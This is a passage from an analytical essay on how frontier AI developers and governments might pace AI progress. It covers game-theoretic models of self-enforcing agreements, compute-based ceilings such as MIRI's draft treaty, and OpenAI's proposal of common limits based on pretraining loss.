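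This assumes that discovery takes away most of the cheat's advantage. In AI it may not, because a company that trains secretly for six months still has the better model when its rivals find out, and can use it to develop the next one. If this lasting lead raises P to 2.5, the right-hand side becomes 0.8 and L can be at most 2. If P reaches 3, the cheat is no worse off than if it had kept the rule, and no detection is fast enough to sustain the agreement. The table shows the longest L at which the agreement holds.

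| Discount factor per period | P = 1 | P = 2.5 | P = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | none |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | none |
| 0.99 | 68 | 22 | none |

The discount factor, d, reflects how long the parties expect the deal to matter, as well as their impatience. If they think there is a 10% chance each month that someone will win the race outright or that the deal will otherwise stop mattering, d can't be above 0.9 per month. An agreement is therefore harder to sustain when the parties think the race is nearly over. The column for P = 3 resembles the gunslingers' problem, which Fearon says repetition cannot solve because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

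The formula also assumes that payoffs stay the same over time, that a breach is always discovered after exactly L periods, and that the other parties respond by racing forever. Real agreements would have false alarms, and a single one would end the deal if the other parties responded this way. Payoffs would probably rise as AI became more capable, so a rule that was self-enforcing one year could fail the next. Inspections can shorten L and penalties can lower T, but neither helps if nobody can tell what counts as a breach. Schelling's example of this problem is a country that promises to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Altman's promise of progress slower than it otherwise could be has the same defect, so its L is effectively infinite.

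### Formal models of the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a fuller version of this calculation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible once the best model gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

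The results depend on the effective hazard, which summarizes the risk of disaster along the racing path. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level on the safety threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing at all times is not. Between these values both are stable, so this range is much like an assurance game. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.

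In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. The leader could slow down until its rival catches up and then race again, while the rival races throughout. This would give the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. Slowing down unilaterally would therefore reduce its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough for a profit-maximizing leader to refuse.

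Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest model for a fixed time. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises above the upper value, pacing is stable only if the delay is no longer than a critical length, as in the formula for L. Above the upper value, pacing is stable with any delay because the danger deters cheating. But mutual racing is also stable whenever there is a delay, so firms could get stuck in a race even if both would prefer to pace.

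*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries and concludes that an agreement holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In its model the critical response window is 6.89 months, though nobody knows enough about AI to be that precise. As in the formula, cheaper monitoring and faster responses make the agreement last longer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how strong the incentive to race is. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it takes 69 months, and the chance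 falls to 4.1%.

Gan traces the race to two causes. A lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and it competes for a commercial prize. Removing the competition for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Its removal closes 65% on average across both possible orders. Requiring every lab to spend at least 25% of its computing power on safety research would do much less, lowering the risk only to 53.6%.

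The 18 months and the 75% are judgments taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, so he partly assumes the race that his model explains. A more robust finding is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs, because its rivals slow down only partially. He makes a similar point about the White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster.

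### Why the speed of change matters

A deal can fail even without secret cheating, because a party that is openly growing stronger can demand better terms later and can't credibly promise not to. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He cites the German leaders of 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but clearly no one could have enforced that promise. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the war by itself, though it probably made Germany's leaders more willing to risk one.

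In his model, a deal breaks if power shifts faster than a certain limit. Two parties share benefits worth 1 in each period. Either can start a conflict, and the winner then takes all the benefits permanently. The conflict could be a war between states or an all-out race for the market between companies. The rising party would win with probability p now and p + s from the next period on. Conflict would reduce the other party's benefits by c per period.

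Suppose the rising party makes the offers. From the next period on, it will leave the other party only what conflict would then give it, which is 1 − p − s − c per period. The declining party therefore compares two totals:

- Conflict now is worth (1 − p − c) / (1 − d).
- Waiting is worth at most 1 + d(1 − p − s − c) / (1 − d), because the rising party cannot give it more than the whole of this period's benefits.

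Waiting is at least as good when

s ≤ (1 − d)(p + c) / d.

This is Fearon's condition with the cost of conflict spread evenly over the periods. With d = 0.9, p = 0.4 and c = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 5.6 percentage points per period.

A single shift of 20 points would take the rising party from 40% to 60%. The other party can get a total of 5 by fighting now and at most 3.7 by waiting, so it fights. To compensate it for waiting, the rising party would have to hand over 230% of one period's benefits, which is impossible. If the rising party instead reaches 60% in four shifts of 5 points, the deal holds at every step. Before the first shift, waiting can be worth up to 5.05 to the other party, compared with 5 for fighting. To keep it from fighting, the rising party must give it 95% of the benefits in the first period, then 90%, 85% and 80%.

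Dividing the same rapid change into more steps would not help. If each period is a year, four 5-point shifts take four years. If the same shifts happen over four quarters, the discount factor for each quarter is about 0.974 and the initial limit on a shift is only 1.3 points, so the deal breaks down. A pacing rule could keep the peace by slowing the change itself, which gives the rising party time to compensate the other party for its growing strength.

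The result depends on who makes the offers. If the declining party makes them, as in Powell's version, and each side loses 0.1 per period in a conflict, the limit rises from 5.6 to about 25.6 points, so the 20-point shift would be safe. The declining party can wait because it expects to keep everything saved by avoiding a conflict. Powell finds more generally that bargaining must fail if power shifts by more than this saving in a single period.

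Both calculations assume that the parties agree on p and know the shift is coming, and that neither is averse to risk. They also assume that the rising party can pay only from the current period's benefits. A rising party with other assets to hand over, such as chips or shares, could survive a faster shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* examines the risk that AI makes power shift too quickly, applying Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence.

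The pacing rule itself can also cause one party to lose ground, as the common limit did when it halved company A's lead. Company A might leave such an agreement early, while its lead was still valuable.

### Bargains over a shared AI's aims

Two parties might try to escape the race by building one AI together. They would first have to bargain over whose aims it should serve. They might agree, for example, to give one party's aims a weight of 40% and the other's 60%.

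Powell lists four conditions under which such a bargain can break down, and all four could apply here. The partners cannot commit to how they will divide the AI's work in the future if they can retrain it. Each can secure a share by force, for example by taking a copy of the model and leaving. Using force wastes part of the benefit, because the two sides must then build and defend separate systems. And their relative strength changes, for example when one partner gains more chips or the engineers who know how to train the next version.

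Suppose the partner with the 40% weight is the one growing stronger, and the numbers are the same as before. If that partner's chance of winning a breakup will rise from 40% to 60% within a year, the declining partner does better to leave now, even if the AI would serve only the declining partner's aims for that whole year. If the rise takes four years, the partnership survives. The AI mostly serves the declining partner during those four years, but afterwards the rising partner can claim 70% of the AI's work permanently. Slower change therefore prevents a breakup without preserving the original weights. A partner who wanted those weights to last would need a commitment device, such as a technical requirement that both partners approve any retraining.

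A concession about the AI's aims can also change which partner is stronger, because an AI that works more for one partner will help that partner grow. Fearon saw the same problem in bargaining over strategic territory. Powell shows that such concessions need not cause a conflict if each shifts power only a little. The danger is a sudden jump in power, as when one side gains a mountain pass. For a shared AI, the equivalent could be gaining the right to start a training run without the other partner's consent. In Powell's version, if conflict destroys a tenth of the benefits, a breakdown between very patient parties is guaranteed only if power jumps by roughly 11 points.

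The two sets of aims may be impossible to combine. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal, since the parties could draw lots with the same odds they would have in a fight and avoid the losses from fighting. The partners could draw lots for control of the AI, but the loser would have a strong incentive to take a copy of the model and leave, so the lottery needs a commitment device too.

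### Why treaties that are kept often demand little

States generally comply with the treaties they sign, which seems to weaken the case for pessimism about promises. Some scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, conclude that enforcement matters little and that most breaches result from vague wording, limited capacity or unexpected change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states choose their treaties, and mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

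The depth of cooperation is the distance between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it. Deeper treaties need more enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them. In one example, two countries would each set tariffs at 100% without an agreement, and the discount factor is 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of no more than 37.19%.

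Cold War arms treaties fit this argument fairly well. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and SALT II allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, since most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded far more and had many more violations. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

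Two arms control treaties are counterexamples. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and START cut nuclear warheads by about 40%, both with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to know how much these treaties changed. That doubt is reasonable, but it also makes their theory harder to test. Trade is better evidence for their theory, because governments made retaliation under the World Trade Organization more automatic as they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers.

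A good record of compliance with AI pacing rules could be misleading. Most of the Claude models of 2026, for example, would have met a cap of 10^26 FLOP anyway. If every developer kept to that cap for a year, their compliance would be almost no evidence that they would obey a rule that delayed their best model by six months.

A shallow rule may still be a sensible place to start. Schelling imagines two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Either might cheat once the other has paid. If they divide the donation into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one payment at a time. Developers could likewise start with short pauses and lengthen them as they see each other comply. This works only while a single breach gains the cheater little. If AI research speeds up so much that one month of cheating produces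 a lead nobody can close, developers who comply with even a one-month pause risk falling behind permanently.

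## Limits on computing power and its growth

Compute is the easiest quantity to write into a pacing rule. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say this is why their draft treaty caps compute, although they would have preferred to cap capability.

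A compute cap can take four forms:

- A run ceiling limits the operations that go into any one model.
- A chip ceiling limits the total computing capacity that a party may own or rent.
- A growth ceiling limits how much that capacity may increase in a year.
- A share ceiling limits the fraction of its capacity that a party may spend on making models more capable.

The H100, an Nvidia chip that people in the field use as a unit of computing capacity, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40% of that speed, a company with 100,000 H100s needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A ceiling of 10^26 operations per training run would let the company train twelve models at that limit every year, whereas a ceiling of 100,000 H100s would let it spend the whole year on a single run of 1.2 × 10^27 operations.

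| Ceiling on | Example | What it slows | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 10^26 operations per model | Building larger models | The number of runs, small experiments, better methods, and how much computing a finished model does to answer a question |
| Total chips | 100,000 H100s or their equivalent | Everything the party does with compute, including serving customers | How the party divides its chips among uses, including one enormous run |
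| Yearly growth | 1.5 times last year's capacity | Expansion | Everything the existing chips can do |
| Share spent on capability | 20% of compute | Training and research | Buying more chips, serving customers, safety research |

A ceiling of 10^26 operations per training run works only if the count includes everything that went into earlier versions of the model. Otherwise, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, release it, and then train it further with another 9 × 10^25. The format of the numbers also matters, because recent chips perform at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues account for this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

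A limit on a developer's chips has to include the chips it rents, since many are available to rent. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

None of these ceilings exists in law yet. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two official thresholds that resemble them, 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the United States' AI Diffusion Framework. A developer whose model crosses such a threshold takes on extra duties but may still train the model.

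### A treaty with very low ceilings

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows what a run ceiling looks like when its drafters want to stop progress towards superintelligence altogether. Its main thresholds are these:

| Operations in a run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
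| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Above 10^23, when further training an existing model | Ban |

These numbers were low even when MIRI proposed them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have forbidden it. The separate limit of 10^23 on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main ceiling by mid-2025, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making large improvements. A company with a 10^26 model could add at most a thousandth of the original compute in further training.

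For a training run in the monitored band, a developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during the run, the treaty's technical body could order a pause.

The treaty would also require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24, so a cluster below that threshold could not do much forbidden training in a useful time. The treaty does not limit how many chips a country may own, and companies could keep using them to run existing models.

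MIRI did not think a compute ceiling would be enough, so its treaty also bans some research. It works from an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Some gains also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

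If a model needs 10^26 operations to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will need 10^23 in a little over six years, which 16 H100s can perform in 73 days. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty, but the rest would probably not last a decade without it.

The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. Keeping the change longer would need the consent of an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either government could therefore keep the ceiling at 10^24 while better methods made it less effective. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a simpler arrangement, in which an international agency can lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

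The restrictions could last for decades. The conditions for lifting them might include years of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

### Limiting the share of compute

A share ceiling asks much less of a company, because it can keep all its chips and go on earning money from them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how it would operate. A company logs every job its chips perform and sorts the jobs into categories:

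- **Serving customers** is the running of finished models for people outside the company.
- **Safeguard classifiers** are programs that watch for misuse.
- **Internal inference** is the running of models for the company's own purposes, such as writing code or practising tasks during reinforcement learning. Part of it counts towards capability and part towards safety.
- **Non-capabilities research and development** has minimal effect on how capable models become.
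- **Capabilities research and development** is all other research and development.
- **Idle compute** includes spare machines and new ones not yet in service.

Work that improves capability counts as capabilities work even if it also improves safety. Serving a customer also counts if the company later trains on the exchange.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company with no limit, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and customer use that feeds back into training takes another 2%, for a total of 66%. Other customer use takes 19%, safeguards 4%, and non-capabilities research 4%, while 7% is idle. Under the limit, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. The company would publish these shares about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

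Companies may be willing to publish figures on their use of computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which followed Amodei's essay, lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company shares with the public. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing.

Cutting the share from 66% to 20% would not cut progress by the same proportion, since research also needs people, or AI systems, to have ideas and write code. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

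pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

Software progress here means roughly the same as algorithmic progress. If labor stays the same, the new pace is (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of the old one. If AI does all the labor and runs on the same restricted compute, labor might shrink in proportion, which would reduce the pace to 30% of the old one. The pace for a company in 2026 would presumably be somewhere between these figures.

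Two things would weaken the limit over time. Better AI could make each unit of research labor more productive, and a 2.7-fold improvement would bring the pace back from 58% to 100%. The company could also buy more chips. If its total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, a 20% share would provide as much computing power after about 16 months as the 66% share did originally. A share ceiling therefore cuts computing power sharply once, and growth then resumes from the lower level unless the parties keep reducing the share or limit growth as well.

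The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expresses the rule as minimums. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. By Tadepalli's formula, with labor constant, progress at 5% would continue at about 31% of its original pace. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which raises the figure to 43%. A minimum of 100% for customers would amount to a pause.

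Requiring companies to publish their safety research is a clever way to separate it from capabilities research. A company that disguised capabilities work as safety work would pay for it alone and then have to share the results with every competitor. The drawback is that companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant.

The definition of "capabilities" is still the weakest part of any share rule. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything a company does would be simple and hard to cheat, but would leave no room for safety work or serving customers. They therefore accept a more complicated definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities. They treat work that uses little compute as negligible. An auditor would have little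 choice but to do the same, although an idea that needs little compute can sometimes be worth more than a month of experiments.

The AI Futures Project notes that a company could also get around the rule by paying an outside firm to generate training data, or by generating a great deal of data itself before the rule took effect. It proposes that companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' exchanges. It also criticizes constant shares because most of the extra time comes while models are relatively weak, when a slowdown is least useful. Governments could instead measure capability and adjust the shares as it rises.

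### How much 10^26 operations can buy

Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of capability.

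Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish says that relying on the higher threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. These thresholds are for regulation, but a 10^26 ceiling on training runs would have the same gap.

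*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of those proposals, including a plan by the AI Futures Project, assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to matter. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guesses that Anthropic's largest models took around 3 × 10^26 operations and that its next one will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, a ceiling of 10^26 would still block the biggest models, at least until better methods brought them under that limit.

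Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, twice the rate that MIRI's drafters used. The time needed for a tenfold saving is then

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in early 2028. Lowering the threshold tenfold, as Anthropic proposes, makes up for 15 months of progress. At MIRI's threefold rate it would make up for 25 months.

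A run ceiling therefore has to fall if it is to keep working. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor a each year and the parties want effective compute to grow by no more than a factor g. Starting from a ceiling C, the ceiling after t years must be

C × (g / a)^t.

With a = 6 and g = 3, the ceiling halves every year. To stop effective compute from growing at all, the ceiling would have to fall to one-sixth of its previous level every year.

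| Years from now | Gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed ceiling of 10^26 | Halving ceiling | Effective compute under the halving ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 36 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 216 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

The parties would have to agree on a, the yearly gain in efficiency, and estimates of it are far apart. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, a ceiling that halves each year lets effective compute grow by 1.5 times, which is much stricter than the parties intended. If AI-driven research raises the gain to twelvefold, effective compute grows sixfold a year, as fast as it would have grown under a fixed ceiling at the old rate of efficiency gain. The companies know their own efficiency better than anyone else, and each has a reason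 to understate it. The parties could revise the ceiling every few months using outside tests, but then the rule would already depend on measuring capability.

The table probably overstates what developers could do under a low ceiling. Davidson (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A developer confined to smaller runs would lose part of such gains, so a run ceiling also holds back some algorithmic progress. The size of this effect is unclear because the companies have not published the data he asks for.

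Even so, a ceiling on the compute used in a single training run leaves most sources of AI progress unrestricted. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60–80% of overall AI progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data making up the rest. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. McCandlish says compute remains an important foundation of AI research. The disclosure therefore undermines ceilings on single runs much more than limits on a company's total research compute.

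### Slowing the growth in chips

Computing capacity is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

Suppose two companies would each have expanded their total computing capacity 2.5-fold a year, but they agree to limit growth to 1.5-fold a year. After three years, each has 3.4 times its original capacity instead of 15.6 times. Neither has had to switch anything off, so this limit should be easier to agree on than a cap on chips set below current levels.

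A ceiling on compute growth slows progress only gradually. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, if labor and the share of compute for research stay constant, 2.5-fold annual growth in compute makes software progress 51% faster each year. Growth of 1.5 times makes it 20% faster, and a complete freeze on chips leaves the pace unchanged. A growth ceiling would therefore be a poor response to a danger expected within months, and makes more sense as a supplement to a ceiling on the share of compute used for capabilities. If that share were cut from 66% to 20%, compute growth would offset the cut in almost three years at 1.5-fold annual growth, compared with 16 months at 2.5-fold.

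The case for limiting research compute also depends on what has driven progress. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI's share falls below half once this is counted. If so, a limit on chips or on the share of compute used for research would affect more of the acceleration than METR's figure suggests.

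### Progress stored up under a cap

Carlsmith worries that progress can build up during a slowdown and then arrive all at once. This could happen with a compute cap, because companies could keep buying chips and collecting ideas while the cap lasted, then use them together when it ended.

The size of the jump depends on the rule. A company that can train a model with 10^26 operations now, and whose capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, could perform 6.25 × 10^26 operations in a run of the same length after two years. If a fixed run ceiling of 10^26 operations ends then, the company can increase its training compute 6.25-fold, which equals about one year of efficiency gains at the sixfold rate. Better methods add little to this jump because the company was already free to use them under the ceiling.

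If the ceiling has been halving, it stands at 2.5 × 10^25 when it ends, and the company can then increase its training compute 25-fold, equivalent to nearly 22 months of efficiency gains. The halving ceiling therefore slows progress more while it is in force but allows a larger jump when it ends. Ending a share ceiling would also have an immediate effect, since the company could move capabilities work from 20% of compute back to 66% without building a new data center.

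The jump would not normally take the company further than it would have got without a cap. An unrestricted rival with the same methods could also have trained with 6.25 × 10^26 operations on the same day, and would have done more research along the way. But the capped company would have skipped the intermediate models. If researchers learn about danger mainly by studying each model before building the next, as Amodei thinks, a 25-fold leap would waste some of the time gained from the cap.

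Developers also can't stockpile ideas as easily as chips. A method that helps only in large runs will be untested when the cap ends, and the developer may need several attempts to make it work. A share ceiling leaves less compute for experiments, so developers come up with fewer ideas. MIRI's treaty would ban the research outright.

The parties could also raise the cap gradually instead of ending it suddenly. If they let it double every three months, a 25-fold increase would take about 14 months, and they could require a safety test before each step. But it would be hard to keep everyone in the agreement until then. The longer the cap lasts, the more a party gains by leaving early, so T in the formula for self-enforcing agreements keeps rising.

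The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has an extreme version of this problem because it lets countries keep their chips. A government that renounced the treaty might be able to build superintelligence before others could intervene. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that attempt to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues let countries keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they rely on verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty to deter such an attempt.

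A growth ceiling is a less drastic way to limit the stockpile. If the company's capacity had grown 1.5-fold a year alongside the halving run ceiling, its training compute could jump only 9-fold after two years, rather than 25-fold. However, the company would also have fewer chips for its customers during those two years.

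## Shared limits on measured capability

A shared capability limit applies to what a model can do, so a party has to stop at the limit whether its model reached it with 10^25 operations or ten times as many. A compute ceiling has to keep falling to have the same effect, because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. The capability limit holds until a party meets the safety condition, even if its models have behaved well in every test, whereas a conditional pause begins when a model fails a safety test.

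Under a synchronized threshold, all parties stop at the same measured capability level and continue together once the safety condition holds.

### Moving on together or separately

The rule between companies A and B was a common limit without a joint release, since A could resume as soon as its own monitoring passed the test. Suppose B, which could complete 52 tasks in December, reaches the limit of 60 the following March, and its monitoring passes in September. The release rule then makes a large difference to A:

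| When a company may pass 60 tasks | A's wait | B's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Once its own monitoring passes | June to December, 6 months | March to September, 6 months |
| Once both companies' monitoring passes | June to the next September, 15 months | March to September, 6 months |
| Once either company's monitoring passes and it shares the method | June to December, 6 months | None |

If the limit lifts separately for each company once it can monitor its own models, each has a strong reason to do its own safety work. Each also has a reason to keep the results secret, because a rival that can't monitor its models stays at the limit. If the limit lifts only when both companies can do this, the frontier slows most, and B can delay A, perhaps deliberately. If one company's success lifts the limit for both, the safety method spreads quickly, but B may decide to leave the work to A.

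### OpenAI's proposal

The most specific proposal so far for a common limit comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss.

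A language model predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Its loss on a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, averaged over the tokens. Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609, so the average is about 0.80. The least probable token contributes two-thirds of the total.

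OpenAI's figures are in this range. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, these models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability is about 50%. He says he doesn't know what they will be, and that developers may not be testing for them.

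The published curve covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with 2.7 years at the older one.

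The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an issue of Zvi's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ord has also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code without improving them as much at other things.

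A study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives some reassurance on this last point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three losses correlate strongly.

Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. A second limit would then apply, and so on. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring and other current auditing methods to become less reliable.

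Pachocki's wording doesn't settle whether the release rule depends on the whole industry reaching a milestone or on each lab reaching it. He writes of what "our ability" must achieve, which sounds like a milestone for the industry. Kaplan restates the idea as something labs could adopt individually, each waiting until it reaches the milestone itself. The difference would matter if one company invented the successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, because others might struggle to make it work on their own models.

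OpenAI has not set a first limit or a date. Pachocki does not put the first limit just above 0.70, although that would be the obvious place for it. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time and hoped the field would agree on common limits. Other OpenAI employees said the company was not making a specific proposal yet.

### Why loss is an attractive measure

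Loss reflects improvements in method that compute ceilings miss. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute.

A developer can also follow the loss during a training run and stop before it crosses the limit. Kaplan, despite his objections, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also stays informative as models improve, because text always contains something that a better model could predict more accurately, while a benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly.

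But nobody knows in advance which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki extrapolated his window from recent progress, so a limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger begins.

### Comparing models that split text differently

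On the day of the proposal, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Suppose companies X and Y test equally good models on the same 1,000 bytes of text, where a byte is roughly one character:

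| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Average loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Total loss | 200 | 200 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Y and let X continue, although the two models predict the text equally well. The solution is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on how a company splits the text:

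loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes.

For X, a limit of 0.70 per token is equivalent to 0.175 per byte. Y would reach 0.175 per byte at 0.547 per token. Neither company has reached that level.

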